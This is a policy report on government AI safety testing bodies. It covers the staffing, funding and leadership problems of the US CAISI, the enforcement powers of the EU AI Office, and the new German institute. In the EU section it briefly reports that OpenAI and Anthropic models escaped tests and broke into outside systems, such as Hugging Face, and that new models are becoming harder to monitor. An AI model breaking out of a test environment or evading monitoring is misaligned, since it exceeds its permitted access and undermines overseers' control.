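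The November elections made that harder to predict. Democrats won both chambers and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another part of the package, which sets safety rules for developers, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats seem at least as keen as Republicans on regulating AI, so a new version of H.R. 9363 could do better than the old one, but CAISI would have to wait for it.

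The Senate has moved no faster. In February, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced an AI standards bill, *S. 3952* (2026). The Commerce Committee, which has the bill, postponed its session on AI legislation from the summer to September because senators could not agree on a package, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

### Hiring on a small budget

CAISI's supporters in government say its main problem is staffing. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He said he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI staff also use. He added that this "does require resources".

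CAISI's exact headcount is not public. Transformer wrote in July that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. AISI has about 200 people, so CAISI would have at most 65 or so. If Transformer counted only AISI's 100 or so technical staff, the number would be closer to 30. CAISI's $10 million appropriation would give 65 people about $150,000 each, which would hardly cover their pay and benefits, let alone computing. The lower number fits the budget better, unless other agencies lend CAISI staff and equipment.

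CAISI is therefore less able than AISI to offer higher salaries. Paying 30 people an extra $100,000 each would cost $3 million, almost a third of the appropriation. Federal pay scales also limit salaries. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using the government's special pay scales for senior specialists and scientists, along with retention bonuses and hiring outside the normal competitive process. Similar exceptions helped AISI grow. But a special pay scale only permits higher salaries, and CAISI would still have to fund them. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew that one too.

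In February 2025, CAISI's staff nearly lost their jobs. The new Trump administration was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). It was targeting employees still on probation, which normally lasts a year after hiring. The AI institute was so new that most of its staff were still in that period. Axios noted at the time that nobody knew whether the administration objected to their work or found them the easiest to fire.

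The institute survived and kept some notable researchers. Its head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. The Associated Press also mentions departures but doesn't say how many. CAISI probably can't compete for many researchers of this calibre, and losing even a few would hurt such a small group.

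### Who has run the centre

Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's director under President Biden, announced her departure in early February 2025, just over two weeks after Trump took office. The director of NIST had left a month earlier, so neither CAISI nor NIST had a permanent head when staff were threatened with dismissal. Kelly wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill.

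The reports on later changes mention no permanent successor until April 2026, about 14 months after Kelly's announcement. CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given its new name and purpose in June 2025, still published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. Good technical staff can evidently run tests without a permanent director. A director matters more when the centre has to defend its budget or its right to publish, and CAISI soon had to defend both.

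Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lasted four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, and some officials thought this was why he was asked to leave. His past job was not a secret when the government hired him. There is a reasonable argument against letting a company's former employee run the office that tests its models, but the government could have handled the conflict of interest in other ways, such as putting a deputy in charge of testing Anthropic's models.

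His removal may also have discouraged other candidates. Many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that develop them. An American applicant who used to work at Anthropic would now have to wonder how long the job would last.

Chris Fall replaced Burns within about a week. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. He resigned on July 20, after three months. Axios called his departure "abrupt", and Financial Express reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. But a Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates for the permanent job.

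The official account that Fall was only ever a stopgap is plausible. He took over in a hurry after the White House unexpectedly removed his predecessor, and he was already a senior adviser in the department, as Bennet (2026) notes in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. His superior also interviewed replacements while he was in the post, which would be unusual if he had expected to stay for years. But the account is weaker because it became public only after he resigned, and it came from an official whom Axios did not name. It also doesn't make CAISI look any more stable. If Fall was a stopgap, Burns, who held the post for four days, was apparently the centre's only permanent director in 21 months.

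Raman, an engineer and former dean at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run NIST, which he had joined only three weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but on November 8, almost four months later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had none. This is a handicap for an organisation that depends on voluntary cooperation, because companies can't know whether the next director will keep to what they have agreed with the technical staff.

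### The halt to published assessments

The White House tightened its control over CAISI during these changes. In May 2026, it told the centre to remove an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal report, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since press reports in July still listed all three companies among those working with CAISI.

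In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on June 2. The same report names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among those officials. Under the executive order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are to build a secret test of models' cyber abilities. Some officials complained that CAISI was already doing this work. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's plans and that the whole administration was "working closely together".

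There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and a public score might show them which model to use. A security agency is used to handling such information. But these risks don't justify withholding every result, and CAISI had been publishing assessments without obvious harm before the halt. It still wasn't publishing in November, although the administration had completed its testing framework in August.

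Objections also came from the president's own party. In a letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Those reports supported the administration's policy of competing with China, so the administration also lost something from the halt. In August other members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

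OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, praised the centre's testing and its relations with the companies. A company's support for the body that examines it can look suspicious, and OpenAI may have preferred CAISI to security officials, who could delay a release without having to explain why. OpenAI had also worked with CAISI's staff since the Biden administration.

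### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA, which cited the technology publication The Information. According to the same account, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI.

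Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret, and neglects privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Others think officials who work near the president could get CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

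Events in the summer partly support the optimists. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's most capable models only days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of those models in June, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings made little difference. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to Trump, including his chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. Being a formally separate part of the Commerce Department at that point did not help CAISI much. Three officials in the White House would at least be closer to such discussions.

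In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, but he named no one from CAISI or NIST to it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. The other members Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

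Both readings can be right. CAISI's officials could influence more decisions but be less free to contradict the people making them. A US cabinet secretary might accept that trade-off, but a foreign government would gain little from it, because it needs findings that it can see and that political staff have not edited. The change in reporting line is more worrying because CAISI has stopped publishing its results. If it still published them, outsiders could compare them with tests by AISI or private researchers and notice if they became suspiciously mild.

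### What a law could change

CAISI exists by executive decision, so an administration could abolish it. H.R. 9363 would make that much harder. It would also reassure people considering a job there that the centre was likely to last, which would help an employer that can't match private salaries.

The bill would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026. Burns lost his job because the White House wanted him gone, and writing the centre into law wouldn't by itself protect its director. Neither Transformer nor Roll Call mentions a provision that would require the centre to publish or bar it from reporting to the White House. Congress could add both, with an exception to the publishing duty for dangerous details. Companies could still refuse to let CAISI test their models, and officials could ignore the results. The extra money would still need an appropriation each year.

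Moving the centre might help more. The bill orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and either join another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which already has secure facilities and supercomputers. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting business conflicts with finding faults in American companies' products. But the White House could pressure the energy secretary just as it did the commerce secretary, so a move would improve the centre's facilities more than its independence.

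Other bills would change who does the testing. The Great American AI Act would have put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors, whom developers would have to hire but whose advice they could decline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require models to be tested before release, but by the NSA rather than CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. The bill would finally give a government tester legal power over American models, but it would also make CAISI's tests less important, and the NSA tends not to publish its work.

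Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, raises a similar doubt in the Associated Press report, asking what role government testing plays if the companies are also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms. The best answer is probably that a company can dismiss a firm it hires, and that private testers lack the government's knowledge of weapons. Both of the government's advantages shrink if companies can also turn CAISI away and if nobody outside the government learns what it found.

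### What CAISI produces compared with AISI

CAISI has a fraction of AISI's budget and counts more than 40 evaluations, while AISI counts more than 30 models evaluated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI may evaluate one model several times and some evaluations take far more work than others.

OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none, according to Transformer. This is the best public evidence that AISI's larger budget buys better tests. However, the companies choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported classified findings that they couldn't publish. Still, a gap of several to none across two companies is hard to explain by selective reporting alone, and more testers with more time would be expected to find more faults.

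CAISI's strongest public work concerns Chinese models. It published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI, which has no legal powers, could test them without asking the company for access. This makes the work more secure than testing that depends on a company's cooperation. Such evaluations would also be useful to other countries whose businesses are considering the same models, but they were among the work that the June order kept from the public.

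Some tests still reach the public through partners. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other institutes can learn from a published test without seeing CAISI's results, but they would need access to the models to run it themselves.

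## The EU AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

### What the law lets the office do

CAISI and AISI need a company's consent to test its model unless anyone can download the model, as with DeepSeek's. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can legally demand access to general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of tasks and power products such as ChatGPT. Their providers have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026.

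All providers must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document their models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber-attack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These extra duties apply even if the developer releases the model openly. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

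Enforcement usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answer is not good enough, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that the Commission can order a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) also mentions powers to interview a company's staff during an investigation and to cut off the company's access to the EU market.

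It is less clear what the office can do before a model is released, when testing is most useful. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists evaluation before release among the new powers. According to a more cautious article in Tech Policy Press, the office has some legal means to act before release if a company plans to offer the model in the EU, because the Act covers risks along a model's entire lifecycle. But the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The newspaper considered that incident a legal grey area.

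A company that has not decided whether to sell a model in Europe could probably argue that the office has no claim to it yet. Before August, early access was voluntary. OpenAI shared a cyber model with EU authorities, while Anthropic initially withheld Claude Mythos, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

### About 40 people for safety

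When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it said the office would begin work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office reached that number about two years later than planned.

| Date | Whole office | Working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 planned | Not stated |
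| May 2025 | 100 | Not stated |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not stated |
| Mid-2026, before enforcement | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| Late July 2026 | About 145 | 36 |

*EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) gives the number for May 2025, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the one for that autumn. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 40 safety staff. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work* (Pisonero Hernández). An official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gave the total of about 145, and the figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The figures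 of 36 and "more than 40" may differ only because of who is counted as a member of the unit.

The office therefore has fewer than half as many safety staff as AISI has technical staff, but perhaps about as many as CAISI has in total. The other hundred or so do different work. One of the six units promotes robotics, another handles innovation policy, and a third writes and applies the rules. An opinion article in European Business Review complains that headline staff numbers don't show this split. It contrasts the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen promised 200 people for that team.

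AP reported at the end of July that the office was expanding by 38 people. In August the Commission advertised about 40 contract positions in two of its units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. These are probably the same jobs, so the two numbers should not be added together.

Critics want a much bigger increase. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 staff, more than the whole office has now. In an open letter, eight think tanks asked for 160 people by 2030, compared with 36 today, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Dagens PS gives a similar estimate of more than 150. These numbers look reasonable given that AISI has over 100 technical staff and doesn't have to investigate companies or defend fines in court.

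The office's budget is harder to compare with AISI's. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, without giving the years it covers. It calls AISI's initial £100 million more than double that amount, but the £100 million wasn't tied to a single year. If the €46.5 million were an annual budget, it would be worth about £41 million, two-thirds of what AISI gets a year, and would have to cover the office's work outside safety too.

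### How the Commission hires

The Commission has permanent officials, who usually enter through EU-wide competitions, and staff on limited contracts. It has used such contracts for many of the AI Office's specialists, including the posts it advertised in August 2026. Hiring rounds in March and July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. Some recruits had strong research backgrounds. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and AISI.

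Applicants normally have to be EU citizens. The rules allow exceptions when the service needs them, but using one can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after criticism from politicians including the French president. The Commission also faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he knew of no fixed quota but thought there was an "implicit political desire" for variety. AISI, by contrast, says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

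Few people in the EU can test frontier models. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says that many people with these skills have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission's selection process takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It was designed to treat applicants from 27 countries fairly, but it works badly when most good candidates already have offers.

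Pay may explain less of the difference from Britain than it seems to, because EU staff pay very little tax. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's 2025 job adverts, a range that may include non-technical posts. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), over 60% more than the top of the EU range. British income tax and national insurance take about £56,000 of a £145,000 salary, leaving about $119,000 before pension contributions. An EU employee on $120,000 who paid no tax would take home about the same. EU staff do pay some tax, so AISI's top pay is probably still higher after tax, but by less than 60%.

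Neither the AI Office nor AISI can match what AI companies pay, and Baneth says the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to raise its offers. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025. The difference in take-home pay between the two is small, so the work or the location may have attracted them as much as the money.

### Two senior posts that stayed empty

When the office opened in mid-2024, the posts of head of AI safety and lead scientific adviser were vacant, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission expected to announce both appointments that summer at the earliest. It took about a year and a half to fill the safety post. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment in December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, and said Delescluse had two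 decades of experience in digital policy.

The lead scientific adviser's post stayed empty for just over two years. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the right credentials and that good scientists would not join an office without a well-qualified leader. The Commission advertised the job publicly in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. It still had no adviser when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

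In the summer of 2026 the AI Office finally appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Advisor. He researches verification and control, including ways to show that partly random systems will stay within set limits, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He will help the office assess and test models. Because of the delay, the office lost most of the time it had to prepare tests before its powers began, while AISI's scientists spent those years building theirs.

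### Buying tests and advice from outside

Using outside contractors is one way for the European Commission to get around these hiring problems. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with separate contracts for different subjects. One covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It is unclear how much testing the Commission has bought this way, from whom, or at what price.

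A contractor can employ people of any nationality, pay them market salaries and start work sooner than a new official could. But the office still has to choose which risks to test and judge whether the contractor brought out the model's full capabilities, which is hard for staff who have never run such tests. Contractors may also work for the companies whose models they are testing. If the Commission fines a company based on a test, the Commission's own staff will have to defend that test against the company's engineers.

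The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. They serve for two years and advise it on advanced models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At least one member comes from outside the EU, so the panel gives the office some access to people it could not easily employ. At a special meeting on October 9, 2026, the panel discussed models that had escaped human control and how well people can still monitor new ones, according to the Commission. The panel can help the office decide what to investigate, but its occasional meetings can't replace weeks of work on a model.

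### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission began by sending letters requesting information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It did not name the companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. He is well placed to know, because his firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of August 29 must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the letters on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

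According to Mondaq, the letters required some developers of the most advanced models to describe their security, their use of independent testers and how they monitor a model after release. They also required more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data to explain how they follow the copyright rules. Most of the letters therefore dealt with paperwork that lawyers can check without running a model.

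It is unclear how binding the letters were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and Virkkunen had told the Parliament that they would become mandatory in August. But Mätzler notes that the Commission titled these "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company can ignore a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Even if the August letters were not binding, ignoring one would have given the office a good reason to look more closely at the company.

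The Commission sent no letter to some developers because it had already been in close talks with them for months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). That is a sensible use of a small team's time, but outsiders can't check what the companies said in those talks. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its letters, according to Arab48.

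In November it put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November there was no public sign that the Commission had forced a company to submit to an evaluation, restricted a model or imposed a fine.

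The procedure for fines was also unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would help an office with few investigators by giving it more time to finish a case. It would do little to make models safer in the meantime, because developers replace them long before such deadlines.

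### Whether legal power can make up for a small team

A small team could be enough because the Act makes developers test their own models and document the results, which the office then has to check. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants active enforcement, says the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If there were ten such companies, 40 safety staff would allow four for each. One well-founded fine would also probably persuade other companies to take the office's questions seriously.

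The law may already have affected the companies' behaviour. In July, before the powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. The coming powers may not have been the only reason, but companies are likely to report bad news early to an office that will soon be able to fine them. AISI cannot threaten a company with fines if it stops cooperating.

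Critics object that the office mostly has to believe what companies tell it. The Future Society and other groups wrote in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risks, but AISI's experience supports the argument. Its testers found safety gaps in companies' models, and the companies presumably did not know about all of them.

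Using the strongest powers would also take political courage. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Blocking a popular American model would anger him more and deprive European businesses of a product they use. The Commission would need very good evidence to justify a block, and it would need testers to produce that evidence. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, has already complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Virkkunen replies that the EU's tools are sufficient.

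They may be talking about different things. The legal tools look sufficient for demanding documents, and the office needed few testers to send 30 letters about training data. But a small staff is a serious limit when the office has to find out whether a model could help someone break into a power station, because it can compel a company to hand over the model but can't compel anyone to find the fault. Even if a company complied with every request, the office could have too few people to examine the model before the next one came out.

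## Smaller and newer institutes: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Germany

The EU AI Office can compel a company to hand over a model but has only about 40 people to examine it. Most other governments with an institute lack this legal power and have much less money than the British. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists institutes in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, among others. Germany decided in June 2026 to build its own, when it could already see what the older institutes had done with their money.

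### Small sums and borrowed hosts

| Country | Start | Host | Money announced at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body | Not established |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million, for the host centre in 2022 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, funded by the state | Not established |
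| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million |
| Germany | Decided June 2026 | Two federal agencies, for now | No official figure |

The table shows how each institute started, and budgets may have changed since. None of these sums is an annual budget. Canada's comes to C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of AISI's annual £60 million. Australia's entire sum is about a quarter of what AISI gets in one year.

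These countries also did not recruit their first directors from AI companies. Japan chose Akiko Murakami, who came from the insurer Sompo, and South Korea chose Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University. This avoids the conflicts of interest that AISI has to manage, but it also leaves the institutes with less inside knowledge of how companies build the latest models.

With so little money, an institute has to use people who already work for someone else. Singapore gave the job to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at a university that already had laboratories, staff and doctoral students. Canada kept a small institute inside the government and sends much of the research elsewhere. Academics propose projects through CIFAR, a research charity, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, does work the government requests.

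Universities can hire foreigners more easily than ministries can, and a professor can work on AI safety without giving up an academic career. But academics want to publish, and most campuses are poor places to keep an unreleased model or classified notes about weapons. Universities are therefore better suited to research on testing methods than to testing unreleased models.

Institutes can also save money by specialising. In 2024 Japan's institute published guides on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and how to conduct red teaming. Companies that follow such a guide pay for the tests themselves, but the institute then learns only what they choose to report.

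None of the five helped test Anthropic's Claude Mythos around its release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* from CERTAIN, a German research initiative on trustworthy AI. Germany was not involved either, which helped persuade its government to act.

### Why Germany decided to build

At the AI summit in Seoul in spring 2024, Germany endorsed a statement in favour of creating safety institutes and linking them, but it did little to follow up for two years. Wählisch recounts that the subject reached a wider public through a debate about whether criminals could use Mythos to attack the country's financial system. On June 8, 2026, the National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute.

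The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the next day that the new body should follow the British example and bring together "top expertise", according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, wanted it to copy AISI "as closely as possible", according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

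The EU AI Office already supervises the same models, with powers that no German institute will have, so the case for a second body is not obvious. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) argues that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the European market as a whole. A German minister may want to know how exposed German banks or power stations are, but the AI Office has no particular duty to find out.

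This is a good argument for having some German experts but a weaker one for a full testing laboratory, because most of what a minister needs to know about a model is the same in Berlin as in Paris. Only the last step, working out what the model's capabilities could do to German systems, is specific to Germany.

Germany issued a joint statement with Britain on June 30, three weeks after the council's decision. Pralle and colleagues take this statement and one Germany made with France as a sign that the new institute will join the international network. By early August, the institute's staff were in contact with their British and French counterparts and with the AI Office.

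Working with AISI could save Germany money on software and methods. It would not by itself give German testers early access to a model, because AISI cannot freely share what companies show it in confidence.

### A quick start with existing staff

The institute began as a "virtual" body made up of people from two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks among other things, covers safety more broadly. In early August, less than two months after the council's decision, a government spokesperson said this core group was already at work. The institute formally launched on August 31.

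Borrowing staff is the fastest way to start, since nobody has to advertise a post or wait for a new budget. The group is first looking mainly at cyber risks and, increasingly, at loss of human control over powerful systems, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a summary of the government's announcement on the city's promotional website. BSI is well suited to the cyber work. But probably few German officials have spent years getting frontier models to show their full abilities, and an agency's best security specialists were presumably already busy.

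Germany's institute still had no head at the end of September, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). It answers to the ministries for digital affairs and the interior, so both ministers will probably have to agree on a candidate. The AI Office's long search for a scientific adviser suggests that Germany should not leave the post open for long.

### Planned money and staff

The government has not said how much the institute will cost or how many people it will employ. Pralle and colleagues could cite only outside proposals, which range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. The higher figure comes from Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), which asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that.

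Bitkom describes its €75 million as the British level. It is worth about £66 million, the amount AISI received in 2025/26. That may already be too low for Germany to keep up with Britain, because the British government announced extra money in October.

Bitkom also wants the government to release the money only as the institute recruits top people. That would keep an understaffed institute from holding funds it cannot use. But it could also make recruiting harder, because a researcher deciding whether to leave a company will want to see secure funding before signing a contract.

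The federal budget for 2027 may not settle the matter. According to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, only three of more than 80 budget lines in the digital ministry's part of the core budget mention AI by name. The government often puts AI spending into lines that also pay for other things. The ministry says it has €80 million for AI applications in administration and business, and in October the government told parliament about a €250 million contract for secure AI platforms. Both sums are for using AI, not testing it, so neither should be compared with AISI's budget.

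### Paying people more than officials

German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, so even a generous budget would not let the institute set salaries freely. Bitkom wants an exemption, and Pralle and colleagues propose getting one by setting up the institute as a limited company wholly owned by the federal government.

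Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which is such a company and has had its own law since 2023. That law lets SPRIND decide for itself when there are compelling reasons to pay someone above the federal scale. It also lets the agency manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation more freely, including by carrying money over into later years. That budget flexibility would help an institute whose work depends on when companies release their models, because it might need a lot of computing power one month and little the next.

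Ministers would keep a good deal of control. As the only shareholder, the government would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions and demand information. Those powers would keep the institute accountable but would also let a minister pressure it. Company status alone would not have protected CAISI's directors or its right to publish.

The company form does not bring higher pay by itself either. Parliament would have to write the exemptions into law, as it did for SPRIND. Britain used higher pay ceilings and exceptions to the hiring rules instead of setting up a company. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether Germany could do something similar within ordinary public law. In July the German government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form.

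### The competition between cities

While these matters were undecided, much of the public argument was about where the institute should be. Germany has long spread federal bodies around the country, and a new one brings skilled jobs. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the federal parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn had the advantage of being home to BSI's headquarters.

The Saarland, a small state on the French border, tried hardest to host the institute. Its capital, Saarbrücken, has a well-known group of AI and cybersecurity research centres, and both agencies that supply the institute's first staff have branch offices there. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, perhaps including rent for a time. Several research institutions signed a letter of support.

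On August 31 the government chose Berlin, reportedly because it wanted the institute close to the ministries. The choice covers only the first phase, and the Saarland's economy minister has said his state will try again for the second. Berlin makes sense for an institute that mainly advises the government, since some of the advice will be secret and some urgent. Saarbrücken would have been more attractive if the main aim were research. Pralle and colleagues also think a capital is probably the easiest place to hire for.

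Splitting the institute between two sites would be a poor use of a small staff, though it would please more politicians. The institute would have to pay twice for the secure rooms and equipment that this kind of team needs.

### What the institute is supposed to do

The council's decision in June seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The government now wants a second phase in which the institute would cover more subjects, hire more staff, study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and share security findings with businesses and civil society. Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister for digital affairs, told parliament in September that he wanted a team that could also help and defend against attacks, rather than a conventional authority. In an emergency, helping the victims of an attack would take staff away from testing models.

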